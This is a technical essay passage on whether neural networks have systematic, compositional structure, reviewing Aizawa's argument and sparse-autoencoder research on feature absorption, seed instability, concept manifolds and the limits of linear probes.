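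The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa then made the same demand of classical theories. In *Explaining Systematicity* (1997), he compared the dispute with famous explanatory contests in the history of science. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* describes his central example, a machine with symbols for John, Mary and Jane and for loving, hating and fearing. The machine's code is fully compositional, but it is not systematic, because the program lets the machine write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane" but none of the reversed sentences.

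Giving the machine a recursive grammar, one whose rules can apply to their own results, doesn't help either. Recursion guarantees some relations between thoughts, so a machine that can represent a sentence S may have to be able to represent "not S" and "not not S" as well. But it doesn't guarantee that a machine that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". Aizawa shows that for any finite set of sentences, there is a recursive grammar that produces some and leaves out others.

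A theorist can always add an assumption that rules out the gaps. Aizawa thinks this explains no more than Ptolemy's account of why Mercury and Venus always appear near the Sun. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had to assume that the circles carrying those planets kept pace with the Sun, but his theory would have worked equally well if they hadn't. In Copernicus's theory, the two planets appear near the Sun because their orbits are smaller than the Earth's, and no further assumption is needed. By this standard, both classical and connectionist theories fail to explain systematicity.

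Goodale and Mascarenhas fall back on the reply that symbol systems are at least systematic by default. They note that dissatisfaction with this reply led Phillips and Wilson (2014) to look for a more exact version in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structure abstractly. Phillips and Wilson wanted to identify which symbolic theories must be systematic.

The standard may also be too strict. Phillips's (2007) review, *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, points out that Aizawa himself says philosophers can't define a correct explanatory standard and so have to reason from historical cases. Planetary motion may be a poor model for cognitive science. Phillips describes an ad hoc assumption as one that is unconnected to the rest of the theory and serves only to fit the awkward fact.

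On that description, Chalmers's two requirements need not be ad hoc. Saying only that some networks have whatever property makes them systematic would be a Ptolemaic move, but explaining why networks acquire that property from something already known about training would not. One candidate explanation is economy, since a network that shares its word and role vectors has far fewer vectors to learn. Researchers would have to show that training favors this economy. They are better placed to do so than researchers who study child development, because they can train the same architecture hundreds of times with different data and random starting points.

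### What does "not designed in" mean?

Critics who object that discovered structure was not designed into the network may mean that it has the wrong origin, that nothing guarantees it, or that it exists only in an analyst's description.

The objection that learned structure wasn't designed is the weakest. Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, describes how training determines what a network's hidden units compute, though nobody specifies their values. The same is true of the neurons in a human brain. None of the definitions in the dispute mentions a designer. Even on Fodor and McLaughlin's strict test, a network that learned to keep each word in a separate bank of units would have classical constituents. Design isn't sufficient either, because later layers may not use the parts a designer provides. A designer knows what the parts are supposed to be, while an analyst has to find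 out, but that is a difference in what people know about the two systems.

Aizawa's machine shows that the complaint about guarantees applies to designed symbol systems too, so it can't be a reason to deny constituents to trained networks alone. But we still need to explain why a network that represents some combinations should represent the rest.

Recent writing on language models often conflates these points. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* applies Aizawa's argument to transformers, the networks behind most language models. It argues that transformers break text into pieces and combine them, but that nothing in the architecture requires them to recombine the pieces systematically. It likens techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step, or training it on human feedback, to Ptolemy's added assumptions. This is a fair criticism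 of anyone who uses those techniques to explain systematicity. But an architecture that doesn't require systematic structure may still acquire it in training, so the argument doesn't show whether any particular model has it. The paper's evidence for pessimism includes examples of models failing to combine familiar steps, but a model with systematic structure could also fail in this way.

Goodale and Mascarenhas distinguish more carefully between having systematic behaviour and explaining it. They discuss Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's method of training a network on many small artificial languages so that it learns to pick up new ones from a few examples. They object, among other things, that Lake and Baroni never say why the method should guarantee systematic behaviour, or what explains it when it appears. This objection would hold even if the network made no mistakes.

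Vegner and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether networks have the structure at all. Greff and colleagues (2020) argued that neural networks fail on new combinations because they cannot bind features together, while Ellie Pavlick (2023) argued that language models can already encode and process symbols.

Any attempt to settle this by looking inside the models faces the complaint about the analyst, the most serious of the three for discovered structure. It derives from Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that vectors have no unique decomposition. Guarini gives two answers to that objection. The first is that written sentences don't come already divided either. Someone could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a classical system gets the right words because it has a mechanism that treats spaces as boundaries. The second is that in a tensor product system we know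 which fillers and roles went into the code.

In a trained network we don't, so Guarini's second answer doesn't help. The first still applies, because the network's later layers may pick out constituents in a vector as a reader uses spaces to pick out words in a sentence. An analyst who claims to have found a constituent therefore has to show that later processing treats it as a unit.

The analyst also has to limit the permitted descriptions in advance. Vegner and colleagues cite linguists who warn that compositionality becomes trivial without a prior theory of what the parts are and how they combine. If an analyst may invent roles as specific as "subject of a sentence whose object is dogs and whose verb is chase", each sentence can have its own vectors, and a sum of fillers and roles will fit any activations, including those of a lookup table. A description that must use the same vector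 for "cats" and the same vector for "subject" in every sentence can fail to fit, so a good fit is evidence that the activations have that structure.

Even then, an analyst can describe the same structure in more than one way. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1). In the standard description, it holds cats as subject and dogs as object. But the first column is also the sum of the two animals' vectors, and the second is the subject's vector minus the object's. An analyst could just as accurately report that the network stores which animals are involved in one place and the difference between them in another.

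For some experiments, both descriptions predict the same result. Reversing the signs in the second column turns the sentence into "dogs chase cats". One analyst would call this swapping subject and object, and the other would call it reversing the difference, but both would have predicted it. Similarly, when McCoy and colleagues edit a model's activations to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model responds as if it had read the altered sentence. This shows that the edited pattern has the expected effect, but other descriptions of the pattern might predict the same effect.

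The two descriptions differ in how freely their parts recombine. Any animal can be the subject with any animal as object, but the sum for cats and dogs makes sense only with the difference between cats and dogs, taken in either order. Combined with the difference between cats and birds, it yields two vectors that stand for no animal. This property of the code, rather than the analyst's taste, gives a reason to treat "cats" and "subject" as the constituents and the sum and difference as by-products. The other description can still be useful, since a later layer that depends only on which animals a sentence mentions could read the sum and ignore the difference.

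## What do the concepts found after training leave out?

Analysts most often use a sparse autoencoder to look for constituents in a trained language model. The autoencoder's list of features is incomplete, but some of the gaps come from the tool and reveal little about the network.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A language model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. Only a few concepts are present at a time, so their vectors can overlap slightly without causing much confusion. Researchers call this superposition. A single number in an activation therefore rarely stands for anything by itself, so the analyst has to look for the vectors that the network added together.

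The analyst first runs the model on a large body of text and records its activations at one layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded five million activations from each of ten models. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each activation h has 768 numbers, and they used a dictionary of 3,072 vectors. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. This produces the code f, which has one number for each dictionary entry. Most of these numbers should be zero, and the rest give the strength of the active entries.
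2. The decoder multiplies each dictionary vector by its number in the code and adds the results, plus a constant vector. The total is the reconstruction, ĥ.
3. A loss function scores the result. It penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and codes with too much activity.
4. The training algorithm slightly adjusts the encoder's weights and the dictionary vectors to lower the loss. The language model itself doesn't change.

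He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the numbers in the code, multiplied by a weight λ that the analyst chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction. Some versions instead penalise the number of active entries. Others keep only the k largest numbers in the code, as Delisle and Tan did with k = 64.

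Preferring sparse codes also addresses Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a vector can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways. With 3,072 vectors to rebuild 768 numbers, many different codes would give the same reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty favors those that use few vectors. But favoring these codes assumes that the network itself combines only a few vectors at a time, and the training does not test whether the network's later layers divide the activation in the same way.

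The penalty can also favour the wrong division. Suppose the vector for "dogs jump" is the sum of the vectors for "dogs" and "jump", as in the example from McCoy and colleagues. A dictionary containing both words can reconstruct the sum exactly with two active entries. If the dictionary also has an entry for the whole phrase, it needs only that entry, so the code is sparser. Only the dictionary's limited size prevents it from storing every phrase this way.

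### Activation that the dictionary misses

Analysts usually judge a dictionary by how much of the variation in activations it reproduces. By this measure, Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96%. But a few positions in each text produce enormous values, and nearly all the variation lies along the single direction these values create. Only about 0.11% of the variation lies in other directions. The dictionary misses a third of that, which hardly affects the overall score. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, the dictionaries missed between 12% and 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

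The model's predictions depend on some of what the concepts leave out. When Delisle and Tan replaced the activations at one middle layer with reconstructions of them, Qwen's average prediction error rose from 2.51 to 2.63. The probability it gave the correct next word or word piece therefore typically fell by about 11%. Across nine models, the fall ranged from 8% to 21%.

Part of this damage came from the method. Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction from the activations before training autoencoders on them, then added it back to the reconstructions. For Qwen, this reduced the rise in prediction error by 44%. The new dictionary still missed about a fifth of the variation in the other directions.

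A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem either. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error, which is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction. They could predict about half of it with a linear function of the activation. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, probably because it includes concepts that only a larger dictionary has room for. The rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers they examined when the number of active entries was fixed.

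Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on each half of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable half gave worse reconstructions, and its entries were harder to interpret. This suggests that the unpredictable half doesn't consist only of ordinary features that the first autoencoder missed. Yet the unpredictable half worsened the model's predictions about as much as expected for its size. Nobody knows what it encodes, and it could include the information about roles that an analyst would need to judge whether the network is systematic.

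### General features that fail to fire

A dictionary can also misrepresent a concept that it does reconstruct. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using a task with clear right answers. They showed Google's model Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. They then trained a probe to detect each first letter from the model's activations and compared it with the most similar entries in published dictionaries.

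One dictionary had separate entries for the lower-case and upper-case letter L. This is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a concept that a smaller one keeps whole. It does little harm here, because an analyst can easily recognise both entries and group them.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, entry 6510 responded to most words that start with S, but not to "short". The model could spell "short", and the probe detected its S. Entry 1085 responded to variants of the word "short" instead. Its vector pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as entry 6510's. But entry 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

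Chanin and colleagues switched off entries one at a time and measured how far the correct letter still outscored the others. For "short", entry 1085 mattered far more than any other. Switching off only the part of entry 1085 that lay outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction, but the dictionary had stored it in entry 1085, the entry for "short".

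The sparsity penalty causes this. An accurate code for "short" has two active entries, one for the word and one for "starts with S". If the word's entry includes the "starts with S" vector, one active entry gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, as "short" occurs only with an initial S, the entry for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present. The experimenters had put the general feature in those examples, so the gap came from the autoencoder.

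On real models, they found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts naturally produce this pattern, which explains why careful training doesn't eliminate it.

*HiPACE* (2026) analyses a related omission, in which a dictionary keeps a general concept such as "fruit" but drops what distinguishes apples, bananas and pears. In its simplified model, using the general entry alone gives a lower objective value when the sparsity penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of specific concepts active at once and α is the size of what distinguishes each from the general concept. For three fruits and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375.

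Researchers can reduce absorption by changing the autoencoder. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranged the dictionary entries in a tree and let a specific entry be active only when its more general parent was active too. The resulting dictionaries matched or outperformed the best existing ones on measures of absorption and splitting.

Absorption can make a systematic network look unsystematic. An analyst who looked only at entry 6510 would conclude that the network represents an initial S in "sand" but not in "short", even though the inconsistency would be in the dictionary.

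### Concepts on curves and surfaces

Each dictionary entry is a single direction. This suits a concept that is either absent or present to some degree, but not one whose values have an order or form a cycle, such as the days of the week. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts of this second kind by running Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that differed mainly in the day, colour, temperature or year they mentioned, and plotting the activations.

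The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a bowl-shaped surface on which hue ran in a circle. Bhalla and colleagues call such shapes manifolds. When they gradually moved an activation from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the positions between the two days were meaningful too.

They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same layer. All five broke the shapes into overlapping patches, using many more entries than the shapes have dimensions. For years, most of the autoencoders had some entries that activated for a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. Together, the entries reconstructed the activations well, so they preserved the shapes. But an analyst who read the labels one by one would not learn that Thursday lies between Wednesday and Friday.

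Losing the order can also hide a rule. If the days of the week lie on a circle, "three days later" could be a single rotation that works for every day. The same rule would look like seven separate facts in a list of seven unrelated entries.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that many negative findings about sparse autoencoders come from a mismatch between the method and the geometry of the activations, not from a failure of the models. Their evidence supports this for the concepts they tested, which were chosen because they vary continuously. A search without preselected concepts also found a new shape, which encoded how uncertain scientific measurements are. It is unclear how many of a model's concepts have such shapes.

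### What belongs to what

Even a complete and accurately labelled dictionary could omit the relations between its concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the active entries are "duck", "capybara" and "perched on", either animal could be on top.

A network could represent which animal is on top by applying a fixed matrix A to the vector of the animal underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas conclude that a sparse autoencoder would probably find 2m vectors in such a network for m concepts, including one for "duck" and another for "duck underneath". They call these duplicates echo features. The vectors would show which animal was on top, but the autoencoder would not find the matrix that turns each concept's vector into its echo.

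That matrix makes the code systematic, because it allows the network to put any animal underneath. Without it, the list looks like the scheme Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, with an unrelated vector for every concept in every role. An analyst who found all the right vectors but not the matrix could therefore mistake a systematic code for an unsystematic one.

Wattenberg and Viégas also describe codes that an analyst might overlook entirely. A network could give the duck and its position the same arbitrary identifier, much as a database links records by number. The identifier would not correspond to anything in the input, so an analyst who labelled it by the inputs that activate it would not learn its purpose. Both scenarios are theoretical, but they show that an ordinary search for features could miss relations that a network encodes.

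In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tested whether information about combinations accounts for part of the reconstruction error. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B together with an extra component that takes the active entries as input, and the error fell by 41.3%. Most of the benefit came from the part of this component that adds up weighted entries, which by itself reduced the distortion of the model's output by 50.9%, compared with 8.6% for the part that responds to pairs of entries. Pairs therefore carry some of the missing information, but this experiment gives no reason to think they carry most of it.

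Simple probes can miss relations too. Several studies concluded that models linking images with text do not reliably match attributes to objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) points out that these studies relied mainly on linear probes, and uses nonlinear probes to look for more complex relationships.

### Is everything in a network a feature?

The hope that larger and better dictionaries will eventually list everything a network represents depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a network's whole computation consists of features, each a direction with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. Lewis Smith, a researcher cited by Engels and colleagues, argued in 2024 that the evidence supports only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis.

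One reason to doubt the strong version is that a computation can involve variables that don't correspond to anything in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. If a network had a similar variable, a dictionary might include it, but an analyst could not understand it without knowing the procedure it belonged to.

A larger dictionary can also be a worse description. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe this, one for each colour and each shape. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination (such as "red circle"), could reconstruct the activations just as accurately and with sparser codes, but it would not show that the network combines colours and shapes. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every activation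 in its training data.

Finally, a network can follow a rule without representing it. A chess-playing network might move its knights correctly even though no activation encodes how knights move. The rule would be implicit in the weights that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit.

A network's rules for combining concepts could easily be tacit without making the network unsystematic. Even Fodor and Pylyshyn, who required a classical machine to have explicit symbols, allowed its rules to be built into the hardware. It would not be surprising if a dictionary of learned concepts had no entry for the rule that any name can be a subject, just as a list of English words doesn't include grammar.

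These arguments show that a dictionary won't necessarily become a complete description just by growing. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful, and the arguments don't establish that any particular network contains counters or tacit rules.

### What can a partial dictionary show?

An analyst doesn't need a complete dictionary to learn what some of its entries do. He et al. looked for entries that were active when Alibaba's Qwen3 models refused a request for help with hacking. They could steer the models towards refusing requests by adjusting selected entries. This result doesn't depend on whether the rest of the dictionary is accurate.

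In an experiment more relevant to structure, Delisle and Tan used sentences containing a subject and another noun, either of which could be singular or plural. They copied the values of five dictionary entries into the original sentence from one whose subject had the opposite number. In Gemma-2-2B, this switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" about 65% of the time. Copying the same entries from a sentence in which only the other noun's number differed did not change the preference. The five entries therefore carried information specifically about the subject's number, but the dictionary missed about a fifth of the variation outside the dominant direction.

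The same experiment shows how easily a failure of the method can be mistaken for a failure of the network. In GPT-2, the edit never worked when Delisle and Tan chose from the 50 entries ranked most important. Many of those entries only helped to rebuild the dominant direction. After they excluded such entries, using the same network and dictionary, the edit worked 9% of the time, and 49% of the time when they doubled its strength.

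Successful edits still don't establish that a network is systematic. Someone who has memorized Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book might know exactly the same words as a native speaker, so a list of those words wouldn't show which of the two can recombine them. Likewise, a dictionary with entries for John, Mary and loving could come from a network that can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", or from one that can represent only the first.

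Missing entries are just as inconclusive. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for Mary as object but none for Mary as subject. The network may be unable to represent Mary as subject, but another entry may also have absorbed the concept, or the reconstruction may have missed it. To find out, the analyst has to run the network on sentences with Mary as subject and test whether its later layers process her the way they process other subjects.

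## Do found concepts stay the same across runs, methods and combinations?

A constituent has to make the same contribution wherever it occurs. Many dictionary entries fail the easier test of reappearing when an analyst repeats the analysis. They can change with the autoencoder's random seed, design and size. They can also stop working when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Any of these changes could come from the method or from the network.

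### Two runs on the same network

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

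To get this figure, they first had to match the entries in the two dictionaries. A dictionary has no fixed order, so entry 12 in one run might match entry 30,000 in another. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each entry with exactly one entry in the other dictionary and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

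Each entry has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the two sets of vectors separately. They counted an entry as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. That threshold allows matched vectors to differ by up to about 46 degrees, so the low overlap isn't the result of requiring nearly identical directions.

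On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries shared 42% of their features. Even across nine runs, about 35% of the entries in any one dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret, so a single run can miss a sensible feature that another run finds. For example, one dictionary had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the entry it was matched with in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

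In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain that the loss function has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small adjustment can improve, and that different starting points lead to different optima. They had still expected these solutions to share more features.

The overlap also depends on the training setup. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. Autoencoders that penalise the total activity of the code were more stable than the TopK type, which keeps only the k largest numbers. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the autoencoder's weights. Among the entries still in use after training, the share that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty disabled most of the dictionary, and in one case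 only 1,699 of 16,384 entries remained in use. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the improvement came from the smaller dictionary.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they argue that researchers should treat consistency as a standard test of an autoencoder, and they report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched entries for a TopK autoencoder on language model activations. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of entries above a similarity threshold rather than an average.

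Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most k scaled dictionary vectors, and different choices of vectors and coefficients never give the same sum. Then a sufficiently varied set of examples determines the dictionary, except for the order and scale of its entries. In artificial data with 16 features, three of them active at a time, TopK dictionaries of the right size closely matched the true one, with an average cosine of 0.97. Real activations fit the theorem's conditions less well, since nobody knows the right dictionary size and the reconstructions leave out part of the activation.

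Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that a dictionary is correct, because every run could make the same mistake. For example, the sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption regardless of the seed.

### What unstable features have in common

Both runs describe the same unchanged network. Their disagreement may still come partly from the network, if there is no single correct way to divide some of its activations.

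In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each of the 16,384 entries in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar decoder vector. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They found more stability than Paulo and Belrose did, but they used smaller dictionaries than the Llama ones and didn't require the encoder vectors to match.

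The stable features also contributed more to the model's predictions of the next word. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much those predictions got worse. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less harm. The automatically generated descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Stable features were also more often about syntactic roles, so the features most relevant to sentence structure are among those less likely to depend on the seed.

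The individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but their vectors were concentrated in a part of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions, and the region found in one run closely matched the region found in others. Different runs may therefore describe the same region using different directions, much as two surveyors can use different axes to locate the same trees in a field.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point in any direction, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty in nearly every run. The twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the vectors learned in different runs occupied similar regions. Since all twenty were in the data, a feature that appears in only some runs may still correspond to something real.

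Runs can also differ when concepts lie on curves or surfaces. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can cover a loop, such as the days of the week, with many different sets of overlapping patches. Two runs may therefore learn different sets that are both correct.

These explanations may not cover every unstable feature. Gerasimov and colleagues say their artificial data shows how instability can arise, not that it always arises this way in a real model. More training doesn't eliminate the instability, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion words and word pieces.

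They also repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its features were stable, but many still received descriptions that scored well on an automatic test. The stability in the trained model therefore reflects something the model learned, but a high-scoring description is not enough to show that a feature was learned.

Even a stable direction may not have a stable effect. Li (2026) tested this on two models that process images in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed one feature from the activations, recorded the change in the model's output, then did the same with the feature's match from another seed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% or 70% of the pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

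In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose's thresholds would count these as close matches, but 208 of them failed. Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image. A constituent has to affect what the network does, so an analyst who wants to show that a feature belongs to the network should check that its effects recur as well as its direction.

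When a region recurs but the features within it don't, an individual entry is a poor candidate for a constituent. The whole region may be a better one, or the network may use particular directions within it that the autoencoder can't single out. Rerunning the autoencoder can't show which is true, because it would only produce more axes for the same region.

### What each design can find

The type of autoencoder partly determines which concepts an analyst can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design works well only if concepts are arranged in a particular way.

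In a standard (ReLU) autoencoder, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so the activations that turn it on all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If one concept's activations sit in the middle of several others, no flat boundary can separate them from the rest, and no single entry can respond to that concept alone. JumpReLU, a variant with a separate learned threshold for each entry, has the same limitation.

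In a TopK autoencoder, an entry is active only if its value is among the k largest. This lets an entry respond to a narrower range of directions, so TopK can separate concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of entries for every activation, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data whose structure they knew. They first created clusters of points on a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate one of these clusters from the rest, but could not separate another. They scored each entry on how well it identified a cluster, with 1 meaning no misses and no false alarms. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on the cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 on the other.

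They then created five clusters, one for each concept, with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK autoencoder captured at least 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. With k set to 40, it would capture the three concepts with the fewest dimensions well and the other two badly. This difference would not reflect how well the data represented the concepts, because all five were equally real.

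Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder called SpaDE to show that a different assumption gives different results. Each entry has a location and responds to an activation when that location is close to it compared with the other entries' locations. SpaDE can also vary the number of active entries. Its best entries scored 1 on both clusters in the first experiment.

The problem also arose with activations from a trained network. Hindupur and colleagues trained a small language model on an artificial grammar with subject-verb-object sentences, and its activations clustered by part of speech. SpaDE's best entries identified parts of speech perfectly, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored lower. Someone using only those two designs might have concluded that the model had no clean category of nouns.

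SpaDE is limited by its assumption that nearby activations represent the same concept. The experiments also focused on concepts that exclude one another, as "noun" and "verb" do for a single word. Constituents have to occur together, so a method that sorts activations into separate groups well may not be good at separating the parts of one activation.

Two designs can give different results on the same network even if the network is consistent. Agreement between designs is weak evidence when they share an assumption, as ReLU and JumpReLU do, because both could miss the same concepts.

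### Is there a right size for a feature?

Analysts must also choose how many entries a dictionary has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives the correct division into features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature can be split further).

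To test completeness, they took dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 and added entries from a larger one to a smaller one. An added entry that improved the reconstruction supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. They found both kinds. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

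Leask and colleagues tested whether entries were atomic by training a second autoencoder on the vectors in a large dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This "meta" autoencoder had to rebuild each of 49,152 entries from a dictionary of 2,304 vectors, using about four at a time. It rebuilt the entry for Albert Einstein from vectors for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Many of the 2,304 vectors resembled entries in ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. So some of the larger dictionary's extra entries were combinations of features that a smaller one stores separately, which the sparsity penalty encourages.

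This doesn't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the entries. Even an exact sum could reflect similarity rather than structure, because a representation of Einstein may resemble those of other scientists without containing "scientist" as a part. The letter E belongs to the spelling of his name, not to the thought of him. To treat "scientist" as a part, an analyst would need evidence that the network uses it separately when it processes Einstein.

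Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise analysts to choose a dictionary size that suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. The lack of a uniquely correct size would not by itself rule out systematicity, which requires at least one division into parts that combine freely and have consistent effects. English sentences, for example, can be divided into words or into smaller meaningful units such as "un-" and "-ed", and the parts recombine in both cases.

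Dictionaries with different features may still agree on what matters for systematicity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the seed changes, but that broader clusters of features may be more consistent. If a network treats all personal names alike, two dictionaries could divide the names differently and still lead to the same prediction about swapping John and Mary.

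### Familiar concepts in new combinations

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) withheld certain combinations of concepts from the training data to test whether a feature still works when its concept appears with others it wasn't paired with in training. Repeating an analysis on the same kind of data can't show this.

The simplest version has three concepts, A, B and C, with at most two present at once. The training data pairs A with B and B with C, and the test pairs A with C. The task is to tell whether A is present at a strength above 0.5. Since A always appears with B in training, a method could do well there by partly tracking B, but it would then fail when A appears with C.

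A linear probe, which draws a flat boundary through the activations, can fail even if it doesn't rely on B. In superposition, there are more concepts than dimensions, so a flat boundary between strong and weak A can bend in the activations. The boundary stays flat if the concepts' vectors are independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as concepts.

Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (−1, −1), and each activation is the sum of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. In the training pairs, the first number of the activation exceeds 0.5 exactly when A's strength does. A probe that uses only the first number therefore gets every training example right.

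| Concepts present | Activation | Probe finds strong A? | Is A strong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 of A, 0.6 of B | (0.8, 0.6) | yes | yes |
| 0.8 of B, 0.6 of C | (−0.6, 0.2) | no | no |
| 0.8 of A, 0.6 of C | (0.2, −0.6) | no | yes |

C lowers the first number, so the probe misses A in the new combination. Retraining on all three pairs wouldn't fully fix this, because no straight boundary works for all of them. The activations (0.6, 1) and (−0.4, −1) both contain 0.6 of A, the first with B and the second with C. Halfway between them is (0.1, 0), which contains only 0.1 of A. Any linear rule that classifies the first two as positive must also classify this midpoint as positive.

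Yet the code is as compositional as a sum can be. A contributes the same vector in every combination, and each activation can be broken down in only one way into at most two concepts with positive strengths. The activation therefore contains all the information about A, but a linear probe can't read it reliably.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how much this matters at a realistic scale. If d is the number of concepts and k is the number present at once, a nonlinear method needs on the order of k ln(d/k) dimensions to recover them. For a million concepts with 100 present, this is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920. Linear recovery needs on the order of (k²/ln k) ln(d/k) dimensions, or about 20,000 in the same example. A typical language model's activations have about 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery. Both formulas leave out constant factors,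 so these figures are rough, but linear recovery needs many more dimensions as more concepts occur together.

### Where the learned dictionaries go wrong

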